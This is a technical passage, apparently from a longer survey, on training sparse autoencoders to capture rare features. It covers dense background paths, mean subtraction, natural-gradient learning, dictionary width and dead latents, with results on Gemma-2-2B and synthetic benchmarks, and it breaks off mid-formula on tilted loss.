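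A high share of predictable error may therefore mean that the background needs a path of its own, or that the dictionary is too small. A path that absorbed all of the predictable error would absorb unlearned rare features along with the background. The map in this experiment was also a full matrix, with as many rows and columns as the activation has dimensions, so its success doesn't show that a low-rank path would be enough, though Engels and colleagues do suggest trying "low-rank dense side channels."

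### Subtracting the mean

The simplest background is a constant, and subtracting the average activation $\mu$ from every input removes it. This made a large difference in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, where Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on $\pi_{0.5}$, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. On their physical robot, all activations shared an offset that made up 88 to 95% of each one's length. With the offset in place, no sparsity weight brought the number of latents active at a time close to their target of about fifty.

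After the mean was subtracted, dictionaries of 8,192 latents worked on two tasks. On one, an average of 39 latents were active and 2.1% of the variance was left unexplained. On the other, an average of 30 were active and 1.5% was left unexplained.

A decoder offset could in principle learn the mean without help. But training failed, possibly because the encoder that Ahmed and colleagues used takes the raw activation as input. Each latent then needs its own offset to cancel the large constant contribution from the mean, and all of these offsets start at zero.

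The part of the network that produces the movements starts from noise and refines its output over ten steps. Its activations change in size and direction from one step to the next, so Ahmed and colleagues subtracted a separate mean for each step rather than one mean overall. The dictionaries for this part still left 43% and 31% of the variance within a step unexplained.

Subtracting the mean also fails to remove any variation in the background's strength. Suppose a background signal has an average strength of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Without subtraction, one latent would fire on virtually every input. After subtraction, the signal is positive on half of the inputs and negative on the rest, so the autoencoder needs two opposite latents that each fire half the time. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents whose directions line up with the decoder offset, as one would expect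 if the strength of the average direction varies between tokens.

### Adding a low-rank path

A dense path handles the variation as well. Let $\tilde{x} = x - \mu$ be the activation after subtracting the mean. The reconstruction is then

$$\hat{x} = \mu + UV\tilde{x} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

As before, $V$ compresses the activation to $r$ numbers and $U$ expands them back to $n$. In Gemma-2-2B with $r = 24$, the path adds about 110,000 weights to the roughly 340 million in a dictionary of 73,728 latents. The limit on $r$ is essential because, with $r = n$, the path could copy its input and leave nothing for the dictionary to reconstruct.

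A builder can train the two parts jointly, with a penalty $S(f)$ that counts or sums only the sparse code:

$$\min\ \Big\lVert \tilde{x} - UV\tilde{x} - \sum_i f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The alternative is to train in two stages. The builder first trains the path alone to minimise $\lVert \tilde{x} - UV\tilde{x} \rVert_2^2$, then freezes $U$ and $V$ and trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the residual, $\tilde{x} - UV\tilde{x}$. In this version the background is "detached", meaning that the sparse autoencoder's errors never change it.

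A path trained alone finds the top $r$ principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. To see why, fix the subspace that the path can write to, and let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The closest point to $\tilde{x}$ in that subspace is the perpendicular projection $UU^\top\tilde{x}$, so the best choice is $V = U^\top$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, with eigenvectors $q_k$ and eigenvalues $\sigma_k$, the average error is

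$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{x} - UU^\top\tilde{x} \rVert_2^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k \big(1 - w_k\big), \qquad w_k = \lVert U^\top q_k \rVert_2^2$$

Each weight $w_k$ is between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to $r$. The error is smallest when the $r$ largest eigenvalues have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so the best subspace is the one spanned by the top $r$ principal components.

This choice depends only on variance, not on how often a direction is active. Suppose a path with one channel can represent only one of two perpendicular directions. One carries a normally distributed background signal with a standard deviation of 2, so its variance is 4. The other carries a feature that fires on 1% of inputs with a strength of 30, so its variance is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 30^2 = 8.9$. A path trained alone learns the feature's direction. The feature then never reaches the dictionary, which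 has to represent the background with a pair of latents, one or the other of which is active on every input.

Joint training favours the opposite split, with the background in the path and the feature in the dictionary. If the dictionary can reconstruct either signal well, the choice depends on the penalty. The code needs an average of 0.01 active latents for these two signals when the background is in the path, and one when the feature is, so a penalty on the number of active latents is 100 times higher for the wrong split. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty, but its limit of $k$ active latents creates similar pressure.

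Joint training doesn't guarantee a better split, because the linear path may learn the high-variance directions before the dictionary has useful latents, and further training may not undo this. Joint training also makes the background depend on the dictionary's size and sparsity, so dictionaries are harder to compare. With a detached background, every dictionary gets the same residual, and the builder can inspect the linear path before training anything else. Builders who use a detached background should select its components by how they fire as well as by their variance.

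### How much of a rare feature the path removes

A detached path that projects onto a subspace removes part of every feature that is not perpendicular to it. If $P$ is the projection and $v$ is a feature's direction, with length one, the path removes $\lVert Pv \rVert_2^2$ of the feature's squared length. Over any complete set of $n$ perpendicular directions, these losses add up to $r$, so a random direction loses $r/n$ on average. For a rank of 24 in 2,304 dimensions, that is

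$$\frac{24}{2304} \approx 1.04\%$$

The feature keeps 99.5% of its length, and a latent can still represent it. Even a path of rank 230 would remove only about 10% of its squared length.

The loss is much larger for a feature that points partly along the background subspace. At a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the subspace, it loses a quarter of its squared length, and at 0.9 it loses 81%. A feature that lies entirely inside the subspace disappears from the residual. The path still reproduces it, so explained variance doesn't fall, but no latent will learn to fire for it.

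A single rare feature adds too little variance to turn a principal component towards it. If it fires once in a million tokens with a strength of 50, it adds only $10^{-6} \times 50^2 = 0.0025$. Removing the dense background risks removing features that the model writes along high-variance directions. Many rare features may share a part that adds up to a large variance. A rare event might also show up as an unusual value of a signal that is always present, such as extreme uncertainty about the next token. A dictionary trained on what remains would miss that event completely.

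The path also makes features easier to detect by removing interference. Suppose that 24 background components each have a standard deviation of 20. A latent that reads along a random direction then picks up noise with a standard deviation of about $20\sqrt{24/2304} = 2.0$. For a feature with a strength of 5, removing that noise is worth losing 1% of the feature's squared length. An ordinary encoder can also learn to avoid the background, but each latent has to do so separately, and a rare latent has few examples to learn from.

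A builder who has a direction $v$ for a concept of interest, for example from a classifier trained on labelled text, can compute $\lVert Pv \rVert_2^2$ in one line of code. If the value is far above $r/n$, the path may be hiding the concept.

### When the two parts are identifiable

Whether data determines its own split into a low-rank part and a sparse part is a question that statisticians have studied under the name robust PCA. Candès, Li, Ma and Wright (2011) considered a matrix $M$ that is the sum of a low-rank matrix $L$ and a matrix $S$ with few non-zero entries. They recover both by solving

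$$\min_{L,\,S}\ \lVert L \rVert_* + \lambda \lVert S \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L + S = M$$

where $\lVert L \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$ and $\lVert S \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $S$. For an $n \times n$ matrix, $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ works. Recovery is exact with high probability if the singular vectors of $L$ are spread over many rows and columns, the non-zero entries of $S$ are at random positions and not too numerous, and the rank of $L$ is at most a constant times $n/(\log n)^2$. Without such conditions, the problem has no unique answer. A matrix with a single non-zero entry, for example, has rank one and is also sparse.

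Engels and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover sparse autoencoders. The sparse part of an activation is sparse only in its code. The decoder turns this code into a sum of directions in which nearly all 2,304 entries are non-zero, and the directions are unknown. Engels and colleagues cite work by Tasissa and colleagues on learning a dictionary from mixed dense and sparse signals, which is closer to this problem.

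The conditions do have rough counterparts. The background should be low-rank and active on most inputs, the features should each fire on few inputs and in varying combinations, and no feature direction should lie inside the background's subspace. If the last condition fails for latent $i$, its direction is $d_i = Uc$ for some vector $c$. For any background values $z$ and any strength $a$,

$$Uz + a\,d_i = U(z + a\,c)$$

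The left side uses both the path and the latent, while the right side uses only the path. Both reproduce the activation equally well, so their reconstruction error is the same. The right side has a lower sparsity penalty because the penalty doesn't apply to the path. Joint training therefore doesn't ensure that a latent represents a rare feature in this position.

### Choosing the rank

The number of dense latents in an ordinary autoencoder gives a starting point for choosing the rank of the dense path. If most of these latents form opposite pairs, they span about half as many lines as there are latents. A hundred dense latents in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B would therefore suggest a rank of up to 50. Middle layers have fewer dense latents, so a lower rank should be enough there.

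A builder can then train with several ranks, such as 0, 8, 24, 48 and 96, at the same L0. The number of dense latents should fall as the rank increases and then level off. Ranks beyond that point bring little benefit but remove more of other features. At 96 channels, the path removes about 4% of a random direction's squared length. On synthetic data with an added background, recall in the rarest frequency band is a more direct test. If recall falls while the number of dense latents is still going down, the path is removing rare features along with the background.

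For a detached path, the kurtosis of each component helps identify sparse features with high variance. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a bell curve and about 98 for an on-off feature that fires on 1% of inputs. A component with very high kurtosis probably belongs in the dictionary. Low kurtosis is weaker evidence that a component is background, because a mixture of many sparse features also looks like a bell curve.

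Unusually long activations can distort variance and kurtosis, so a builder should look for them first. If one token in a thousand has an activation 100 times as long as the others, it contributes ten times as much squared length as all the rest together, and the first component will mostly describe that token. Ahmed and colleagues excluded two such tokens from every frame in one of their policies.

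### Evidence from Gemma-2-2B

Deng, Jin and colleagues tested this design most directly in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. They added a linear path of rank 24 to BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The path reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same sparsity, both autoencoders also did better on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation with the path than without it. The sparse probing result is stronger evidence, because Chanin's audit found that targeted probe perturbation, at the metric's usual setting, was unrelated to dictionary quality.

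Having fewer dense latents frees places in the code. In the earlier example of forty latents that take up 20 places, removing 84% of the latents would free about 17 places. Rare features may benefit, but none of the reported figures measures whether they do. The free places could just as well go to more detailed versions of common features.

Deng and colleagues found that the path had absorbed mainly the top principal components and the outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates with unusually large values. Sun and colleagues, however, found that few dense latents align with the top five components. Both findings can be true if most dense latents lie between the sixth and 24th components.

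The model relies heavily on the absorbed part. Removing it from the activations raised the next-token cross-entropy loss to 7.5 times its normal value. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span nearly the same subspace, raised it to only 2.8 times. The gap may arise because the path includes a few directions with low variance but a large effect on the output. Or, if $UV$ is not an exact projection, subtracting its output may not simply delete a subspace and could, for example, overshoot along some directions.

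An increase this large also makes the result harder to interpret. Guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a cross-entropy of about 12.5, and a 7.5-fold increase from any starting value above 1.7 would exceed that. The damaged model was therefore probably making confident wrong predictions, because its later layers were receiving activations unlike any in training. The model clearly depends on something in this subspace, but that may be little more than values staying in their normal range. Replacing the path's output with its value on another token would test this. For the direction with 593 latents clustered around it, described earlier, this kind of replacement barely changed the model's output.

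Deng and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the sparse dictionary also holds this information. In the first, removing the 787 latents most closely aligned with the absorbed part raised the loss to 2.9 times its normal value, far less than removing the part itself did. In the second, they classified MMLU exam questions by topic. Removing 2,048 topic-related latents left the accuracy almost unchanged, while removing the absorbed part reduced it from 98.7% to chance. They conclude that a sparse dictionary spreads this content redundantly over very many latents. The path therefore carries information about a text's topic, so a builder can't treat its contents as noise.

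### Linear paths in transcoders

Linear paths have also been added to transcoders, which predict the output of one part of a network from that part's input, again through a sparse code. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) adds a linear path from input to output and calls the result a skip transcoder. It had a lower reconstruction error than a plain transcoder, and its latents were just as interpretable. Since the output differs from the input, a full-rank path can't solve the task by copying. It fits the linear part of the computation, and the latents account for the rest.

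Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dense States*, built such a module into a working model. Their system, LSTR, solves problems by producing a series of internal vectors in place of written reasoning steps. At each step, it predicts the next vector $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ from the current hidden state $h_t$:

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = W_{skip}\, h_t + W_{dec}\, s_t + b_{dec}$$

The code $s_t$ has at most 128 active latents, and $W_{skip}$ is a full matrix that starts at zero. Wang and colleagues train both parts jointly but add a separate loss on the linear path's own prediction. This combines the two training methods described above, because the added loss trains the linear path to explain as much as it can by itself while the sparse part is also learning.

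They measured the importance of each part in two ways. When they removed the linear path from a trained model, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 40.2% to 0.3%. When they instead trained a new model without the path, it scored 35.3% on the same problems and averaged 47.3% over four problem sets, compared with 48.4% for the model with the path. The trained model therefore depended on its linear path, but training without the path preserved most of the accuracy. Deng and colleagues' 7.5-fold increase is the first kind of result, because Gemma was not retrained after the removal.

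The sparse part of LSTR remained important despite the full-rank path beside it. Removing the ten most active latents at each step lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for removing ten active latents chosen at random. Training without the sparse part lowered average accuracy over the four problem sets from 48.4% to 43.9%.

### Does a dense path hide computation?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to make a network's internal activity readable, but a dense path moves part of that activity out of the sparse latents. If that part includes the topic of the text, the model's uncertainty and the current position in the sentence, someone who looks only at the latents will miss all three. They might also miss signs of deception, if the network represents them along the same directions.

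Important computation can occupy a small subspace. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. A sparse autoencoder found latents related to the task, such as latents for counting markers, but setting them to zero barely reduced accuracy at any stage of training. The addition remained spread over a low-dimensional surface in activation space. A narrow linear path would probably absorb much of that surface. This example doesn't show how often the same thing happens in language models, which are far more varied than a network trained on one kind of sum.

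An ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't make the dense background readable either. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and in the modular addition networks the sparse code missed the main computation even when there was no dense path. Forcing dense signals into a sparse code may only scatter them, as Deng and colleagues' tests with 787 and 2,048 latents suggest. For similar reasons, Sun and colleagues object to penalties that push autoencoders to drop their dense latents, and they recommend designs that reserve capacity for dense subspaces. A dense path also collects the background into 24 numbers per token, which an investigator can study with classifiers, steering or graphs of their values across a text.

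Those 24 numbers can't be interpreted individually without further work, because training doesn't determine which mixture of signals each channel carries. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $A$, the paths $UV$ and $(UA)(A^{-1}V)$ give exactly the same output. Dense latents have a milder version of this problem. They fire together so often that a mixture of two signals can reconstruct the activations as well as the signals themselves, and Sun and colleagues found that latents tracking the position in a sentence often tracked the position in a paragraph too. For a signal with labels, such as the distance from the last full stop, a linear classifier on the 24 channels can find the right combination. Unlabelled signals are harder to find, and an investigator would have to look for combinations whose values stand out on a small number of tokens.

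## Training the dictionary to learn rare features

A dense path can free places in the sparse code, but the dictionary won't necessarily learn rare features to fill them. Under the usual loss, finding a rare feature reduces the error very little, and a latent that has started to learn one improves slowly.

### Why training neglects rare features

Suppose a feature fires with probability $p$ and strength $m$, and no other feature overlaps with it. If the dictionary has no latent for it, the squared error rises by $m^2$ on each input where it fires, so the average error rises by $p\,m^2$. In the synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the rarest feature has a firing probability of 0.0005 and an average strength of 4:

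$$p\,m^2 = 0.0005 \times 4^2 = 0.008$$

The benchmark's activations have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, so their average squared length is $28^2 + 5^2 = 809$. Missing the rarest feature adds about 0.001% of that to the error, while missing the most common one adds $0.4 \times 5^2 = 10$, or 1,250 times as much. If a dictionary missed 4,096 features as rare as the rarest, a quarter of all features, its error would rise by 33, about 4% of the average squared length.

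Rarity makes a feature harder to learn because dictionaries have a limited number of latents and training has a limited number of steps. The sparsity penalty does not cause the difficulty. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per active latent, a latent for this feature reduces the average reconstruction loss by $p\,m^2$ and adds $p\lambda$ to the average penalty. Both amounts are proportional to $p$, so the latent lowers the total loss at any frequency as long as $m^2$ is larger than $\lambda$.

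To see the effect on training speed, suppose a latent already fires exactly when the feature does, with the correct strength, which we can set to 1. Only its direction $d$ still differs from the true direction $v$. Half the average squared error is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,\lVert d - v \rVert^2$, and its gradient is

$$p\,(d - v)$$

For a feature that fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs, a training step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta p$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the error halves in 17 steps for a feature that fires on 40% of inputs and in nearly 14,000 steps for one that fires on 0.05%. A larger step size would speed up both, but too large a step makes the updates for common features overshoot.

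### A learning rule that compensates for rarity

If the gradient is too small by a factor of $p$, one remedy is to divide by $p$. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, derive a general version of this correction. Their design, BeFOND, has no encoder. It works out the code for each input over several steps and gives each latent $i$ a probability $r_i$ of being on. With those probabilities fixed, the decoder matrix $W$, whose columns are the directions $d_i$, changes at the rate

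$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \eta\,\big(\langle x\,r^\top \rangle - W E\big)\,E_p^{-1}$$

The angle brackets denote an average over a batch. Entry $(i, j)$ of the matrix $E$ is the inferred share of the batch on which latents $i$ and $j$ are both on, so the diagonal contains each latent's firing probability. $E_p$ is the same matrix under the model's prior over which latents are on.

Including $E_p^{-1}$ changes this rule from ordinary gradient descent on the reconstruction error to natural gradient descent, which measures an update's size by how much it changes the model's predicted data distribution. Turning a rare latent's direction barely changes that distribution, so the natural gradient allows a larger turn.

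Theorem 4.2 of the paper compares the two rules. If $W^*$ is the best dictionary for the fixed codes and $E_p = E$, then

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \frac{dW}{dt} = -\eta\,(W - W^*)\,E \qquad\qquad \text{natural:}\quad \frac{dW}{dt} = -\eta\,(W - W^*)$$

All errors shrink at the same rate under the natural gradient, but under the ordinary gradient they shrink at rates proportional to the eigenvalues of $E$. Every diagonal entry of $E$ lies between its smallest and largest eigenvalues, so the error takes at least $\rho_{\max}/\rho_{\min}$ times as long to shrink in the slowest direction as in the fastest, where $\rho_{\max}$ and $\rho_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest firing probabilities. If the probabilities follow a Zipf-like law, $\rho_i = c\,i^{-\alpha}$, that ratio is $K^\alpha$ for $K$ latents, or 128 when $K = 16{,}384$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The benchmark's probabilities range from 0.4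 to 0.0005, so its slowest direction takes at least 800 times as long as its fastest.

Most sparse autoencoders are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. That size is proportional to $\sqrt{p}$ for a latent's gradients, so Adam changes a learning rate proportional to $p$ into one proportional to $p/\sqrt{p} = \sqrt{p}$. Vafaii and colleagues show that the bound then falls to $K^{\alpha/2}$, which is about 11 in the example and 28 for the benchmark's range. Their calculation assumes that the true codes are known and independent, and it holds Adam's estimates fixed at their values at the solution.

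The theorem assumes that the noise is equal in all directions and that the batch, the codes and the prior stay fixed during the update. The condition $E_p = E$ also requires the prior to match both how often each latent fires and how often each pair fires together. If the two matrices differ by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$, a weaker result guarantees at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the ideal rate.

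The theorem also describes only how fast the dictionary approaches $W^*$, the best dictionary for the current codes. If no latent fires on a rare feature's inputs, $W^*$ has no direction for that feature, and approaching it faster doesn't help. A learning rule can't supply missing examples either. In a batch of 2,048 inputs, a feature with a firing probability of 0.0005 appears about once on average, and 36% of batches don't contain it. Dividing by $p$ magnifies the noise in that one example as much as the signal, so the learning rate must be low enough to average over many batches. In the main synthetic run, BeFOND's learning rate falls from 0.02 to 0.00001.

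### Results on the synthetic benchmark

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on a version of the benchmark with 16,384 latents, one for every true feature. They paired latents with features one to one and averaged F1 over the rarest quarter of the features. Every feature in that quarter counts toward the average, so leaving rare features out of the dictionary can't raise the score.

| Design | Rare F1 | MCC | L0 | Dead latents |
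|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.952 | 0.898 | 36 | 0.3 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.824 | 0.813 | 30 | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.726 | 0.784 | 54 | 570 |
| Standard (L1) | 0.524 | 0.651 | 35 | 149 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 0.583 | 20 | 5,159 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 0.536 | 35 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 0.483 | 45 | 8,092 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.846 | 0.841 | 35 | 495 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.729 | 0.861 | 40 | 367 |
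| BatchTopK, modified | 0.585 | 0.812 | 45 | 504 |

The first seven rows are averages over three runs, while the modified designs had one run each. The modifications, described below, mainly prevent dead latents, which no longer fire. They more than doubled Matryoshka's rare F1 and nearly quadrupled JumpReLU's, so dead latents explain many of the rare features that the standard versions missed. BeFOND still leads, but the fairest comparison is 0.95 against 0.85 rather than 0.30.

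Matching Pursuit had the lowest F1 in the earlier comparison with 4,096 latents, but here it does best among the unmodified competing methods. This may be because it has less need to combine unrelated latents to explain the activation when the dictionary has a latent for every feature.

To separate the effects of inference and learning, Vafaii and colleagues also trained versions with ordinary gradients. The version with natural gradients for both inference and learning reached a rare F1 of 0.28 after 1,000 updates. The versions with ordinary gradients for learning only, or for both, didn't reach that score in 100,000 updates. But each version was tuned separately, so they also differ in learning rate, prior and the length of the decoder directions. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it the natural gradient caused.

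The mean-field baseline also infers each code over many steps, but it learns its dictionary with Adam. Its rare F1 of 0.73 is well above the scores of the versions with ordinary gradients and well below BeFOND's, as expected if Adam corrects for only part of the difference in frequency. This is a second piece of evidence for the theory, but it is weak because these systems differ in other ways too.

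### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND and competing methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens and dictionaries of up to 524,288 latents. With the largest dictionary, BeFOND scored 0.827 on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about a city can be changed without changing others, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. BeFOND did better on both halves of the score, as swapping its latents changed the intended fact more often (0.800 against 0.719) and left the other facts unchanged more often (0.854 against 0.776).

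BeFOND's gains on probing were smaller. A classifier restricted to one latent was right 78.9% of the time with BeFOND and 77.4% with Matryoshka. With five latents, BeFOND led BatchTopK by only 0.3 percentage points.

BeFOND also needed fewer training tokens. After about 6 million, it matched the one-latent probing accuracy of a dictionary of the same width from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, which had trained on 8 billion. However, Vafaii and colleagues first whitened the activations, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance, and they used 500 million tokens to estimate the scales. Estimating the scales takes much less compute than training, but it makes the total saving in data smaller than the roughly 1,000-fold difference in training tokens. Whitening also shrinks high-variance background directions relative to the others,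 which may account for part of BeFOND's lead over Gemma Scope. It doesn't explain the lead over BatchTopK and Matryoshka, because they had whitened inputs too.

BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND took 989 seconds to process a million tokens on eight high-end GPUs, while BatchTopK took 70. At those speeds, training on the full 50 million tokens would take nearly 14 hours with BeFOND and about one with BatchTopK. BatchTopK could process about 700 million tokens in that time, so a comparison at equal computing time would be more useful to a builder with a fixed budget.

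All the direct evidence that BeFOND detects rare features better comes from synthetic data. BeFOND's latents are either on or off, which suits a benchmark where most features fire at a fairly constant strength.

### How wide the dictionary has to be

The most obvious way to cover more features is to add latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple model of what the extra latents learn. Suppose all features are equally strong and perpendicular, and one latent is enough for each. The best dictionary of $N$ latents then represents the $N$ most common features, because each of those reduces the error more than any rarer feature would. The $k$-th most common feature therefore gets a latent only if $N$ is at least $k$.

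This is one way to understand the earlier estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens may need a billion latents. If firing probability is inversely proportional to rank, the dictionary width required to include a feature is inversely proportional to its firing probability. But the result depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody knows for the features of a real model. A once-in-a-billion feature ranks 100 millionth if $p_i = 0.1/i$, but about 215,000th if $p_i = 0.1/i^{1.5}$, which is within reach of existing dictionaries.

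Wider dictionaries also need more data. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew with the number of latents $n$ as roughly $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Ten times as many latents would then need four to four and a half times as many tokens. Each token also takes about ten times as much compute, so total compute rises by a factor of 40 to 45. If the number of active latents per token stays the same, the average latent is active on fewer than half as many tokens. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

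Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens, enough for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens to appear about 40 times. The autoencoder still lost a great deal of information. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

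Existing tests show little benefit from extra width. When Vafaii and colleagues widened BatchTopK from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, its one-latent probing accuracy rose from 76.7% to 77.3%. Probing tests mostly common concepts, so the new latents could still be useful.

### Common features that take up many latents

Extra latents may not go to rare features. The simple model assumes that one latent is enough per feature, but some features, possibly including the days of the week, have several dimensions. Michaud and colleagues call these feature manifolds. When they trained autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to dozens, with each latent covering a shorter arc.

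In their general model, a dictionary assigns $n_i$ latents to feature $i$ so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the remaining loss on that feature when it fires. For a feature with a single direction, $L_i$ drops once, when it gets its first latent. For a manifold, it may fall gradually, as $n^{-\beta}$, so one more latent saves about $p\,\beta\,n^{-\beta-1}$.

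Suppose a manifold is active on 40% of inputs and has $\beta = 0.05$, roughly what Michaud and colleagues measured for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. When the manifold has $n$ latents, adding another lowers the loss by $0.02\,n^{-1.05}$. Giving a latent to an ordinary feature that fires once in a million tokens lowers the loss by about $10^{-6}$, ignoring the sparsity penalty. The rare feature therefore gets no latent until the manifold has about 12,500.

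If feature frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and every feature is a manifold, the number of features the dictionary finds grows in proportion to its width $N$ when $\alpha < \beta$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ when $\beta < \alpha$. In the second case, a growing share of latents goes to features the dictionary already represents. One manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was the only manifold and $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

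Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real dictionaries are in this position, and their experiments give a strong reason to doubt it. Every point on the hollow spheres is the same distance from the centre. When they let that distance vary, as it would if a feature could be strong or weak, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. A circle would then take up four latents instead of dozens.

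The evidence from language models is indirect. If many latents covered one manifold, neighbouring latents would have nearly identical decoder directions. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, few latents have such close neighbours. Some dictionaries contain 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues examined, all those neighbours were dead.

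They also found that firing probability in two Gemma Scope dictionaries falls with latent rank as about $i^{-0.74}$ and $i^{-0.57}$, which they take to suggest an $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7. But the exponent in their model is $1 + \alpha$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, and then it could not exceed $\beta$. Either reading is uncertain because latents don't correspond one to one with features. A builder can check for the problem by training dictionaries of several widths and counting how many of the added latents are near-copies of existing ones.

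### Reviving dead latents

A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can't learn anything. The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, called AuxK, gives dead latents something to learn from. During training, it counts a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. On each input, it then takes the dead latents with the largest encoder outputs, typically 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct the main autoencoder's error $e = x - \hat{x}$:

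$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error. The extra loss increases computation by about 10%. The error contains both missed rare features and dense background, so a revived latent may learn either.

The modified designs in the table use other methods. JumpReLU and Matryoshka regularly resample inactive latents by pointing them towards current reconstruction errors and resetting the optimiser's records for them. For the first 90% of training, BatchTopK uses a rule called MinFire, which reserves a place for each latent's strongest output in every batch. All three also lower the learning rate towards the end of training and have new sparsity targets, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed.

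MinFire may explain why the modified BatchTopK has a good MCC but a much lower rare F1. With a batch of 1,024 inputs, it pushes each latent to fire at least once per batch, about twice as often as the rarest feature does. The reserved places can also take up to 36% of the batch's total. Under these conditions, latents could learn accurate directions but still fire on the wrong inputs.

All these methods need a rule for how long a latent can go without firing before it counts as dead. On the benchmark, the shortest such window covers about 100,000 inputs, during which even the rarest feature fires 50 times. Features in a language model can be much rarer. A latent that correctly represents a concept appearing once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of not firing in any given 10 million tokens. AuxK would usually count it as dead and train it to fit whatever error is present, which could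 erase the feature it had learned. Anyone looking for very rare features should therefore lengthen the window as training goes on, or exempt latents that have fired strongly on a few inputs.

### Training on selected data

Another approach is to make the feature less rare in the training data. If a concept appears once in a million tokens of general text and once in a thousand tokens of selected text, training on the selected text raises both $p\,m^2$ and the gradient a thousandfold. Muhamed and colleagues introduced specialised autoencoders based on this idea in 2024. They start from a small sample of text about a subject, search the model's training corpus for similar passages and continue training an existing autoencoder on those passages.

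Muhamed and colleagues expanded a physics sample from 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. Searching for passages by meaning, using vectors from a language model, worked better than matching keywords, especially when they tested the autoencoder on a different kind of physics text. The specialised dictionary also covered more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on general text. They counted a word as covered if it was among the ten words that at least one latent promoted most strongly.

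Their best-known result comes from a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. They trained it on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so that it could rely on gender, and then removed latents related to gender. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession was 76.0% with a general autoencoder and 88.5% with a specialised one.

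That gain shrank to half a point (89.0% against 89.5%) when they also retrained the classifier after removing the latents. Gender is a common concept in biographies, so the experiment is better evidence about adapting a dictionary to a type of text than about rarity. A harsher test may be more relevant, in which they kept only 4,096 of the general autoencoder's 32,768 latents, so that many features were missing. Worst-group accuracy after retraining the classifier was 57.1%, and specialised training raised it to 88.5%.

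The approach requires examples to start from. This requirement is reasonable for toxic language or a branch of physics, but a safety team looking for an unknown form of deception may have no examples. A poor sample would also make the search return the wrong passages, and the dictionary would then specialise in something else.

### Tilting the loss

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss itself, with a method called tilted empirical risk minimisation. It replaces the average of the losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$ in a batch with

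$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\Big)$$

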